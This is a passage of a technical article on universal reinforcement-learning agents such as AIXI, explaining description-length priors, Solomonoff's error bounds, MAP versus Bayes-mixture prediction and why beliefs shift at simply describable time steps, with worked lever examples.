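# Description-length and state-count priors over world-models in universal agents, and their finite-time behaviour

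## World-models, priors and the agents that use them

A universal agent is a theoretical decision-maker that begins with almost no knowledge of its surroundings, considers every computable hypothesis about them, and acts on what its experience makes likely. Nobody can build one exactly, because the calculation it needs is uncomputable, so researchers study it as an idealised limit of learning and planning. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction with sequential decision theory. Every such agent needs a prior, a set of starting weights over its hypotheses. The usual prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions as computer programs. A rarer kind bases each hypothesis's weight on the number of internal states in the machine that computes it. Both can give good guarantees about the agent's beliefs in the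 long run, but its beliefs after ten observations, or even ten million, depend heavily on how the prior distributes its weight.

### The loop and the lever

The formal setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a loop. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands and the observations camera images, with a human supervisor supplying the reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. The setting allows the next percept to depend on the entire history, and it allows actions that lead into traps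 the agent can never escape.

The environment is the process that produces the percepts. The agent can access it only through the loop, so it works with world-models. A world-model $\nu$ is a hypothesis about the environment that gives a probability $\nu(e_t \mid h, a_t)$ for each possible next percept $e_t$, given the history $h$ and the agent's action $a_t$. Environments and world-models are the same kind of mathematical object, and much of the literature uses one word for both.

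A small example is enough to show most of what matters. An agent sits before a lever and has two actions. Leaving the lever alone brings a reward of 0.5 every time. Pulling it brings either 1 or 0, and the agent has three world-models of the lever:

- *Always*: every pull pays 1.
- *Until-N*: a pull pays 1 at any step up to and including step $N$, and 0 at every step after that. Let $N$ be 10 for now.
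- *Random*: each pull pays 1 or 0 with equal probability.

A universal agent has infinitely many models in place of these three, namely all the computable ones.

### Machines, programs and their lengths

"Computable" means that some Turing machine can do the calculation. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A fixed table lists, for every combination of state and symbol under the head, which symbol to write, which way to move, and which state to enter next. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, give this table for a machine with five states and two symbols:

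| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | halt | 0LA |

The entry 1RB means "write 1, move right, enter state B". The machine starts in state A on a tape full of zeros. It writes a 1 and moves right, does the same in states B and C, then writes a fourth 1 in state D and moves left into state A. There it reads a 1, so it follows the other entry in the first row. It halts after 47,176,870 steps, when it first reads a 0 in state E.

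A universal Turing machine can imitate any Turing machine. Its own transition table is fixed, but it reads a description of the machine to imitate from its input. In Leike's definition, a machine $U$ is universal if for every Turing machine $T$ there is a binary string $p$, called a program, such that $U(p,x) = T(x)$ on every input $x$. Once a universal machine is chosen as the reference machine, every computable hypothesis has programs, each with a length in bits.

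Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines that share a pair of tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape. A world-model is then any program that could take the environment's place, reading actions and writing percepts in turn, without looking ahead to future actions.

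If every binary string counted as a program and each program of length $\ell$ had weight $2^{-\ell}$, the weights would have an infinite sum, because the $2^\ell$ strings of each length would contribute a total of 1. The standard remedy is to use a prefix-free set of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 1110 form such a set, but 01 could not be added because it begins with 0. A sequence of fair coin flips, written as bits, starts with a given program of length $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. It cannot start with two different programs from the set, since one would have to begin with the other. The weights are therefore probabilities of mutually exclusive events and sum to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality.

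Program length also gives a measure of how complex a string is. Of all the programs that make the reference machine output $x$ and halt, take the shortest and count its bits. That number is the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, written $K(x)$:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a typical record of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. $K(x)$ cannot exceed the length of $x$ by much. Hutter gives the bound $|x| + 2\log_2|x|$ plus a constant, which is roughly the length needed to quote $x$ in full and mark where the quotation ends. The same measure applies to a world-model once it has a standard encoding as a string.

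No algorithm computes $K$. One can approach $K(x)$ from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far, but a shorter program that is still running may later print $x$.

How long would one have to wait before giving up on it? The busy beaver function, which goes back to Tibor Radó in 1962, answers exactly this. $BB(n)$ is the longest finite running time of any halting machine of size $n$. Size can mean program length in bits, but in the classic version it is the number of states of a two-symbol machine that starts on a blank tape. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. The last belongs to the machine in the table above, and Blanchard and colleagues proved that it is the winner by settling the fate of 181,385,789 machines inside a proof assistant. (The notation has shifted over the years. $BB(n)$ once meant the largest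 number of 1s that a halting machine leaves on its tape; running time is the sense that matters for priors.)

The function outgrows every computable function. If some computable $f$ always stayed at or above it, anyone could run an $n$-state machine for $f(n)$ steps and, if it had not halted by then, conclude that it never would. That would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* puts the sixth value already above $10\uparrow\uparrow10\uparrow\uparrow10\uparrow\uparrow8.1$, where $10\uparrow\uparrow k$ is a tower of $k$ tens. On 30 October 2026, the page still counted 1,303 six-state machines whose behaviour nobody had settled.

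Programs that never finish leave a mark on the probabilities too. Take a world-model that flips a coin, writes a reward of 1 on heads, and on tails runs forever without writing anything. It gives probability 1/2 to a reward of 1 and probability 0 to a reward of 0, and the other half is missing. A probability assignment of this kind is a semimeasure. Formally, a semimeasure gives the empty string a probability of at most 1, and

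$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_a \nu(xa),$$

so the probabilities of all continuations of $x$ may add up to less than the probability of $x$ itself. For an ordinary probability measure both relations are equalities. Universal agents have to live with semimeasures because no general test can weed out the programs that fall silent.

There is more than one way to treat the missing probability. Solomonoff's normalisation scales the remaining predictions up until they sum to 1, keeping their ratios. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses another reading, in which the missing part is the chance that the history ends, in effect the agent's death, after which no reward arrives. The choice can affect what the agent does, because on the second reading an action that might make the world-model stop producing percepts lowers the agent's expected future reward, even though no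 percept ever shows a loss.

### One update, with numbers

Back to the lever. Let the prior weights be 1/2 for *Always*, 1/4 for *Until-10* and 1/4 for *Random*. The agent pulls three times and receives 1 each time. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior weight $w(\nu)$ by the probability that the model gave to those percepts, then divides by the total:

$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}, \qquad \xi(h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(h).$$

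Here $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ assigns to the percepts in the history $h$, taking the agent's actions as given. The result is the posterior, the agent's belief after seeing the data.

| World-model | Prior | Probability of three payouts | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Always* | 1/2 | 1 | 16/32 | 0.64 |
| *Until-10* | 1/4 | 1 | 8/32 | 0.32 |
| *Random* | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.04 |

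The Bayes mixture $\xi$ averages all the models' predictions, weighting each by the current belief in that model. Its probability of a payout on the fourth pull is $0.64 + 0.32 + 0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.98$.

If the payouts continue through step 10, *Random* falls to about 0.0003, while *Always* stands at 0.666 and *Until-10* at 0.333. The ratio of *Always* to *Until-10* is still 2 to 1, as it was before the first observation, because the two models made the same prediction at each of the ten steps.

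At step 11, a payout refutes *Until-10*, whose weight drops to zero and stays there. A missing payout refutes *Always* in the same way and leaves *Until-10* with more than 99.9% of the belief. Leike points out that only deterministic models are refuted this way. An unlikely percept weakens a stochastic model such as *Random* without refuting it.

Some agents use a single model instead of the whole mixture. The MAP world-model (for "maximum a posteriori") is the one with the highest posterior probability, here *Always*. If the prior weight of each model is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, then finding the MAP model amounts to minimising

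$$K(\nu) - \log_2 \nu(h),$$

the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to encode the data with the model's help. Leike presents this as the minimum description length principle. A prior weight of 1/2 corresponds to 1 bit and a weight of 1/4 to 2 bits, so after three payouts the totals are 1 bit for *Always*, 2 for *Until-10* and 5 for *Random*. Just before step 11 the difference between the two kinds of agent is plain: the MAP model predicts a payout with certainty, and the mixture puts the chance at two in three.

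### Choosing an action

An agent that cares about the whole future runs into a technical problem, since an endless sum of rewards may be infinite. Discounting solves it by giving later rewards less weight. In the common geometric form, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the agent's patience, and the agent tries to maximise

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\left(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right),$$

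where the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the total between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first 29 steps carry over 95% of the weight; with $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes 299 steps.

AIXI's decision rule is to choose the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the Bayes mixture. In the notation of Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, the agent picks the action $a$ that maximises $Q(h,a)$, and unrolling that quantity by one step gives

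$$Q(h,a) = \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid h,a)\left[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(hae,a')\right].$$

The sum runs over possible next percepts $e$, each with its reward $r$. The maximum inside the brackets is there because the agent will choose again at the next step, using what it has learned by then. Hutter's original version also alternates averaging and maximising, but it sums undiscounted rewards up to a finite horizon and weights each program that fits the history by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length.

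At step 11, after ten payouts, let $p$ be the agent's probability that the lever still pays, ignoring its small remaining belief in *Random*. If the agent pulls and the lever pays, it collects 1 at every step from then on, for a total of 1. If the lever fails, the agent gets 0 now and takes the safe 0.5 at every later step, for a total of $\gamma/2$. Under the rule, pulling is therefore worth $p + (1-p)\gamma/2$, compared with 0.5 for leaving the lever alone for good. With $p = 2/3$, pulling is better for every value of $\gamma$.

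Swapping two of the prior weights gives *Until-10* a weight of 1/2 and *Always* 1/4. The first ten steps go as before, but $p$ at step 11 is 1/3 and pulling is worth $(1+\gamma)/3$. A patient agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ values pulling at 0.63 and pulls, mostly for the information. An impatient agent with $\gamma = 0.3$ values it at 0.43 and does not pull. Its beliefs and choice are the same at step 12, so it never pulls again.

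If the environment is *Always*, this agent gives up half of its possible reward forever. It expects 0.5 and gets 0.5, so nothing in its experience will ever correct it. Its on-policy beliefs, which concern the actions it takes, are right, but its off-policy beliefs, which concern the actions it does not take, are wrong. Leike shows that this hazard is general. A Bayesian agent whose mixture includes the environment eventually learns the value of its own policy, but it may not learn the value of actions it never tries.

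Universal agents do not strictly need world-models. Kim and Lee construct one that predicts its own future returns directly, without simulating the environment, and prove that it comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour in the long run, provided its class of predictors contains the true one. The agent still averages over a class of hypotheses about returns under a prior, so its designer must still decide how to set the weights.

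### Why something has to rank the models

The three lever models could have started with a weight of a third each, but infinitely many models cannot share weight equally. If every model had the same weight $c$ above zero, the total would pass 1 after about $1/c$ models, and if $c$ were zero, no evidence could ever raise a model's weight. So the weights in any prior over an infinite list of models must shrink toward zero. At most a thousand models can have a weight of 1/1000 or more, and all the rest, however reasonable, have less. A prior is universal if it gives positive weight to every model in a class containing all the computable ones, and there are infinitely many such priors.

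The rules of probability determine how an agent gets from prior to posterior but, as Hutter notes, leave the prior itself open. Hutter uses Occam's razor to choose it, giving simpler models more weight. That still requires a measure of simplicity, such as the number of bits in a program or the number of rows in a machine's table, and these measures differ. AIXI's optimality does not help with choosing a prior either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, but the average is weighted by the universal prior, so a different prior makes a different agent optimal.

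Data do not always make the choice of prior irrelevant. A model overtakes a rival with $2^k$ times its prior weight only if it assigns the data more than $2^k$ times the probability that the rival does. If two models have agreed on everything so far, the ratio of their weights is still the prior ratio. With infinitely many *Until-N* models in the class, the agent is always in this situation, because at every step some values of $N$ still lie ahead. Early mistakes can also have lasting effects. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that under a badly chosen universal prior AIXI may never converge to optimal behaviour. The questions are therefore how to rank the models and what an agent will believe and do before the evidence can overrule that ranking.

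## Weighting world-models by description length, 1964 to 2005

The oldest way to rank models by length needs only a universal machine and a coin. Flip the coin over and over, write the results on the machine's input tape as if they were a program, and see what the machine prints. If some short program prints a given string, that string has a fair chance of turning up, because only a few flips have to come out right. Solomonoff's 1964 proposal was to use this chance as the string's prior probability. For a string $x$ and a reference machine $U$,

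$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum leaves out any program that merely extends another one already in it. The machine reads its input and writes its output in one direction only, so it can never take back a symbol, and it may go on printing forever. For now the data are a plain sequence of bits that nobody's actions influence.

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's who put the theory on a rigorous footing around 1970, started from the models instead. His list contains every semimeasure that some machine can approximate from below, which takes in all the computable probability measures. The description-length version gives each model $\nu$ on the list a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$ and averages:

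$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

### One family, two recipes

The two recipes are closer than they look. A program for a universal machine has two parts: an index $I(i)$, which picks a machine $T_i$ from a list of all machines, and the input for that machine. Suppose $T_i$ just copies its input. Fed with coin flips, it prints a fair coin-flip sequence, which is the *Random* model of the lever. So the first flips choose a model and the later ones supply the chance events inside it. Sorting the programs by their first part turns Solomonoff's sum into

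$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-|I(i)|}\,\nu_i(x),$$

where $\nu_i(x)$ is the chance that $T_i$, fed with coin flips, prints something that begins with $x$. This is already a mixture of models.

Each of the two priors was long known to be at most a constant times the other. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved the stronger result that the two recipes produce exactly the same family of priors. The sum above is half of the proof. The other half starts with any mixture whose weights a machine can approximate from below, and splits each weight into powers of two. For example, a weight of 3/8 is 1/4 plus 1/8, so its model gets one index of two bits and another of three. Kraft's inequality guarantees that indices of the required lengths can all be assigned, and the machine that uses them has the mixture as its coin-flip prior.

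On one fixed machine, though, $M$ and $\xi$ are usually different numbers. The weight of a model in $M$ adds up the contributions of every index that leads to it, while its weight in $\xi$ depends on its shortest description alone. To turn $\xi$ into a coin-flip prior exactly, one has to change machines. (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a third convention, which gives each index $i$ the weight $2^{-K(i)}$ and then sums over all the indices of a model.)

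Young (2026) showed in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a mixture of universal mixtures is itself a universal mixture. But Wood and colleagues also found priors outside this family that have the same main guarantee. One example is a universal mixture altered so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each. No universal machine has this prior, because some programs on any such machine print nothing, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 as the first bit must sum to slightly less than 1.

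### Does simplicity count twice?

*Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, a question on an online forum, asks whether the factor $2^{-|p|}$ rewards simplicity a second time. A 1,000-bit program can be padded to 2,000 bits with code that never runs in nearly $2^{1000}$ ways. A prediction made by a short program is therefore also made by an enormous number of longer ones, which seems to favour simple predictions even before length is penalised.

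The replies showed how much weight the padding adds. If the machine needs $g$ bits to mark off the dead code, there are $2^{1000-g}$ padded versions with a weight of $2^{-2000}$ each, and together they add $2^{-1000-g}$ to the original's $2^{-1000}$. Padding of other lengths adds similar amounts. The markers for the different lengths must themselves form a prefix-free set, so by Kraft's inequality all the padding together can at most double the weight. Padding raises the weight of a rival whose shortest program has 2,000 bits in the same proportion, so the ratio of their weights stays near $2^{1000}$.

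The questioner's second point is correct. If every program below some huge length ($10^{90}$ bytes in the question) gets the same weight, short programs are still favoured by about the same margin, because they have more padded copies. Simplicity is therefore counted once, through either the weights or the copies. One reply added that a length penalty is hard to avoid anyway, because the number of programs grows exponentially with length and their average weight has to fall at least that fast.

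Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, goes further and doubts that the guarantees depend on simplicity. Replacing the fair coin with a biased one, or with any computable random source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, yields the same family of priors. Probability is then no longer tied so directly to program length, but the guarantees still hold because they rest on a property that every set of positive weights has. The argument seems right about the long run, but at finite times the weights matter a great deal, since the weight of the true model determines the size of each guarantee.

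### Dominance and the error bound

The property in question is dominance. No term in the mixture is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term:

$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x) \quad\text{for every model } \mu \text{ and every string } x.$$

Almost everything else follows from this line. Take logarithms and change the signs:

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu).$$

The quantity $-\log_2\xi(x)$ is the mixture's total log loss on $x$, which adds $-\log_2 p$ for each bit to which the mixture gave probability $p$. The mixture's loss therefore exceeds that of $\mu$ by at most $K(\mu)$ bits on any data.

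Suppose the data come from a deterministic model with a 100-bit description. The model predicts every bit with certainty and has no loss, so the mixture's loss can never exceed 100 bits. Whenever the mixture gives the wrong bit the higher probability, the right bit has a probability below 1/2, which adds more than one bit of loss. A predictor that always chooses the bit the mixture rates more probable will therefore make fewer than 100 mistakes, however long the sequence runs. The same bound allows the mixture to give even odds at each of the first 100 steps, so it may have learned nothing useful by then.

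When the model $\mu$ is itself random, the sensible comparison is between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. Solomonoff's bound, from 1978, limits the total squared difference. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, give it for any mixture that contains $\mu$; with description-length weights it reads

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\sum_a \big(\mu(a\mid x_{<t}) - \xi(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2,$$

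where $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$, $a$ runs over the possible next symbols, and $\mathbf{E}$ averages over data drawn from $\mu$. The proof has three steps:

1. By dominance, $\ln\big(\mu(x)/\xi(x)\big)$ is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ for every string, so its average is too.
2. The probability of a string is the product of its next-symbol probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, with one term for each time step. The average of each term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.
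3. At each step, the KL divergence is at least as large as the squared difference.

For the 100-bit model the cap is 69.3. If the mixture misjudges some symbol's probability by more than $\varepsilon$, that step uses up at least $\varepsilon^2$ of the total, which limits how often it can happen:

| Error larger than | Expected number of such steps, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 277 |
| 0.1 | 6,931 |
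| 0.01 | 693,147 |

These are averages. Poland and Hutter add that the chance of exceeding one of them a hundredfold is below 1%.

Recent statements of the bound differ in their constants. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, bound the total squared error by $k\ln\sqrt2$ plus a constant for a $k$-bit source of random bits. This is half the figure above because they count the error on only one of the two symbols. For a computable sequence, they bound the unsquared error by $k\ln 2$ plus a constant. They add the constants because they allow any prior that dominates the whole class.

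Dominance also connects the prior with ordinary statistics. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, built one machine that draws a parameter from a statistical model's prior and then generates data from the model. Because Solomonoff's sum includes this machine, $M$ does nearly as well as Bayesian learning with that statistical model. On $n$ independent observations, the loss of $M$ exceeds that of the best parameter by at most about $\lambda\log n$ plus a constant. In well-behaved cases, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. The bits that describe the model go into the constant, so their contribution to the bound does not grow with $n$.

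### The cost of betting on one model

The MAP predictor has a far weaker guarantee than the mixture. Poland and Hutter proved that its total squared error is also finite, but the bound is of order $1/w$ rather than $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true model. For the 100-bit model, the bound is roughly $10^{30}$ rather than 69. Poland and Hutter also showed that MAP prediction does this badly on some classes of models, including classes of biased coins. Their paper *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* also gives the exponentially larger bound for the class of all programs on a universal machine.

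The lever example shows where the factor comes from. Suppose an agent pulls the lever at every step and has 1,000 models, *Until-1* through *Until-999* plus *Always*. Their prior weights are almost equal, but models in which the payouts stop earlier have slightly more weight. The lever always pays. At step 2 the MAP model is *Until-1*, which wrongly predicts no payout. At step 3 it is *Until-2*, which makes the same error. The agent follows each false model in turn and makes 999 confident mistakes.

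The mixture gives "no payout" a probability of 1/1000 at step 2, then 1/999, then 1/998, and so on up to 1/2. These errors add up to about 6.5, just under the cap of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. The total is small because the mixture's error when a model is refuted is only that model's share of the remaining belief, whereas the MAP predictor makes a full mistake each time.

In practice, people often have to use MAP prediction because averaging over a large class takes too much computation. Poland and Hutter point out that training a neural network with a complexity penalty and then predicting with it is roughly a MAP method. The worst case also requires an unlucky prior. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* examines for which classes MAP prediction avoids the exponential factor.

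### What a change of machine can do

All these figures depend on $K$, and $K$ depends on the reference machine. The usual defence is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each reached in the 1960s. Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines. Because $U$ can imitate $V$, there is a fixed string $q$, in effect an interpreter, such that $U(qp) = V(p)$ for every program $p$. If $p$ is the shortest program for $x$ on $V$, then $qp$ is a program for $x$ on $U$, and so

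$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + |q|.$$

Swapping the machines gives the same inequality in the other direction, with a different interpreter. Each interpreter's length depends on the two machines but not on $x$, so it is a negligible part of the total for a long enough string.

When data are few, the length of the interpreter may dominate the error bounds. Suppose the interpreter takes 1,000 bits. A model that takes 100 bits on one machine may then need 1,100 on the other, which raises the cap on total squared error from 69 to 762 and the cap on mistakes from 100 to 1,100. This difference matters little after a million observations, but after 500 the invariance theorem is uninformative. A program on either machine can quote any 500-bit string in about 520 bits plus a small overhead, so the string's complexities on the two machines could hardly differ by 1,000 bits even without the theorem.

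Sterkenburg attributes the problem to the order in which the machines and the data are chosen. If two machines are fixed first and the data then grow, the complexity per bit converges to the same value on both. But if the data are fixed first, the two complexities can differ by any amount, because one can build a machine that prints those data in response to a one-bit program. Despite invariance, for any two of these priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other, and the choice of machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large.

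### A prior that nobody can compute

As with $K$, one can only approximate $M(x)$, here from below, by adding $2^{-|p|}$ each time a new program $p$ prints $x$. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that no program can compute $M$ exactly. Suppose one could. Then another program could use it to print 0 wherever $M$ gives the next bit a better than even chance of being 1, and 1 otherwise. $M$ gives each bit of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But the sequence is computable, so a model that predicts it perfectly has some positive weight $w$ in the mixture, and by dominance $M$ must give the first $t$ bits a probability of at least $w$. This is a contradiction once $t$ is large enough that $2^{-t} < w$.

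No computable method can learn every computable pattern, because one can use the method to construct a computable pattern that it fails to learn. Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic in 1963.

The predictions are harder to approximate than the prior. A prediction is a ratio of two values of $M$. The estimates of both values rise as computation continues, but their ratio can rise or fall, so an intermediate estimate of a prediction is not a reliable lower bound. Sterkenburg concludes that no computable approximation has the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive, and that the theory gives little help in choosing between approximations.

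How much does a small approximation error cost? Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors whose KL divergence from the mixture is at most $\eta$ bits over the entire sequence, a model for neural networks that researchers train on the output of random programs. In an environment $\mu$, the total squared error is then at most of the order of

$$K(\mu) + \eta\,2^{K(\mu)}.$$

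With $\eta = 0.001$ and the 100-bit model, the second term is about $10^{27}$. The proof that such losses can occur takes an opening that $\mu$ always produces but to which the mixture gives only a tiny probability $q$, and replaces the next $N$ predictions after it with coin tosses. Under the mixture, the opening is so rare that this adds at most $qN$ bits to the expected loss. Under $\mu$, the opening always occurs, and each replaced prediction can add 1/2 to the squared error. An allowance of $\eta$ permits about $\eta/q$ such replacements.

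The extra error, averaged over environments drawn from the prior, is only of order $\eta$. A learned predictor can therefore score very well on average and still fail badly in an environment with a long description.

### From sequences to agents

AIXI needs a mixture over world-models that respond to actions. Leike and Hutter define this mixture with the same weights, $2^{-K(\nu)}$. It still dominates each world-model for every sequence of actions, and the same proof gives Solomonoff's bound.

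What changes is the meaning of the average. In step 1 of the proof, the average runs over data as they actually arise, and for an agent that means the histories that its own policy produces in the environment $\mu$. On those histories the squared errors in its percept predictions have a total of at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. The value of a policy depends on the whole future and not just on the next percept, but a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 covers this: under dominance, forecasts of the entire future converge with probability 1. If the agent follows policy $\pi$, then

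$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t) \to 0,$$

where $V^\pi_\nu(h_t)$ is the reward that $\pi$ can expect after history $h_t$ according to $\nu$. This is on-policy convergence. It gives no assurance about any other policy, which is how the impatient agent, once it had stopped pulling the lever, could undervalue it forever.

According to Leike and Hutter, this lack of exploration is why AIXI does not reach optimal behaviour even in the limit. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds phases in which it seeks information for its own sake, and its value, averaged over time, does approach the optimum.

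The bound also depends on the complexity of everything an agent perceives, even if the agent cares about only a small part of it. A camera image contains a lot of complicated detail, for example, but the rule that links it to a reward may be simple. Bauwens and Kuznetsov studied how well the prior predicts such a part, using sequences like 00 11 00 00 11, in which every second bit repeats the one before and the others are arbitrary. The errors on the predictable bits go to zero, but for some computable patterns their sum grows without limit, a little more slowly than $\log N$ over $N$ steps. The best bound Bauwens and Kuznetsov could prove on the sum of the squared errors is exponential in the length of the pattern's program.

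Error bounds are better for labels. If a $k$-bit program with a fixed limit on its running time assigns a label to each input, the total squared error on the labels is bounded by a polynomial in $k$, however complicated the inputs are. If the prior also takes the inputs as given, as AIXI's mixture does with actions, even the sum of the unsquared errors is finite.

### When the errors come

A cap on total error does not determine when the errors occur. Poland and Hutter warn that it does not even imply that the squared error at step $t$ eventually falls faster than $1/t$, because the errors need not shrink steadily. A large mistake can follow a long run of nearly perfect predictions.

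A short program can print an extremely long run of 0s before switching to 1s if it simulates a busy beaver, the machine that runs longest before halting among those with the same number of states and symbols. A two-symbol busy beaver with 20 states has a table of 40 entries. Each entry is one of 84 possibilities (two symbols, two directions, and 20 states or a halt), so about 256 bits describe the whole machine. The program prints a 0 for each step of the simulated machine, then prints 1s forever once the machine has halted. If the simulation code takes another 144 bits, the complete program is 400 bits long.

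The mixture soon predicts zeros, since "print 0 forever" is a very short program, and it is right for $BB(20)$ steps, until the first 1 arrives. The two programs agreed on every earlier bit, so nothing in the data could have shown that a 1 was coming. The guarantee still holds, because a 400-bit model allows up to 400 mistakes and the mixture had made hardly any.

No refinement of the bound can fix this, because the last mistake can come later than any step one could calculate from the length of the true model. Suppose some computable function $f$ gave, for every $k$-bit model, a step after which the mixture never again favours the wrong bit. If the example has $n$ states instead of 20, the program's length grows only a little faster than $n$, but the switch comes at step $BB(n)$, which for large $n$ is later than the step given by $f$. By then the mixture's predictions have converged so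 closely on the all-zeros sequence that it is almost certain of another 0, so it favours the wrong bit.

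## Why belief can shift abruptly at simple times, 2007 to 2016

As a regular sequence such as a long run of 0s continues, the probability that the mixture assigns to a break in the pattern shrinks unevenly. It jumps up when the number of the current step has a short description, as $2^{20}$ does, and then falls back.

In the lever example, the jumps come from differences in the prior weights of the *Until-N* models. A program for *Until-N* has to contain $N$, and the rest of the program is the same for every $N$, so the model's prior weight is about $2^{-K(N)}$ times a constant. *Always* has a fixed weight. As the payouts continue, they rule out the *Until* models one at a time. Of the models left before step $t$, only *Until-(t−1)* predicts no payout at that step. Its share of the remaining belief is about $2^{-K(t)}$, because $K(t-1)$ and $K(t)$ differ by at most a constant.

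Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proved the same for the full class of computable models and for any computable sequence. Let $k$ be the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence, and call the first departure from it a break. Up to constant factors that depend on the reference machine,

$$2^{-K(t)} \;\lesssim\; M(\text{break at } t \mid \text{no break before } t) \;\lesssim\; 2^{\,2k-K(t)}.$$

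For the lower bound, any program that fits the data so far can be modified by putting in front of it the shortest program for $t$ and a small routine that runs the original until $t-1$ symbols are out and then prints a wrong one. The modified program is longer by $K(t)$ bits plus a constant. Every program that fits the data has a modified version, so the modified programs' share of the total weight is at least about $2^{-K(t)}$.

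The upper bound works because $t$ can be computed from any program that breaks the pattern at step $t$, by running it alongside the $k$-bit program for the regular sequence and counting the symbols until the two outputs differ. The breaking program must therefore have at least $K(t)-k$ bits, less a constant. The combined weight of such programs is also bounded, however many there are. The strings "regular until step $t-1$, then broken", one for each $t$, form a prefix-free set, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. If a machine can approximate such a list of probabilities from below, Levin's coding theorem bounds each one by $2^{-K(t)}$ times a constant, which here is about $2^k$. Dividing by the probability of the data so far, which is at least $2^{-k}$, adds the second $k$ to the exponent. For an unbroken run of payouts, $k$ is small, and both bounds come to $2^{-K(t)}$.

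### Step 1,048,576 and its neighbours

A program that describes $2^{20}$ needs the number 20 and an instruction to raise 2 to that power. By the general bound $K(n) \le \log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ plus a constant, the 20 takes about 9 bits. A random number between $2^{20}$ and $2^{21}$ has 20 binary digits after its leading 1, and almost certainly no program can shorten the description of these digits by more than a few bits. The program must also specify how many digits there are, which takes about 9 more bits.

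| Step | What the program must contain | Bits | Chance of a break, constants left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{20}$ | the exponent | 9 | 1 in 512 |
| A random step between $2^{20}$ and $2^{21}$ | the number of digits and the digits | 29 | 1 in 537 million |

The mixture makes a break at step $2^{20}$ about a million times as likely as a break at a typical step nearby. The hidden constants could change that ratio a good deal, since 20 bits is small compared with the length of an interpreter. At step $2^{1000}$ the difference in description length is 1,000 bits, which no reasonable constant would cancel. Breaks are also more likely at steps like $2^{20}+1$, which take only a few more bits to describe.

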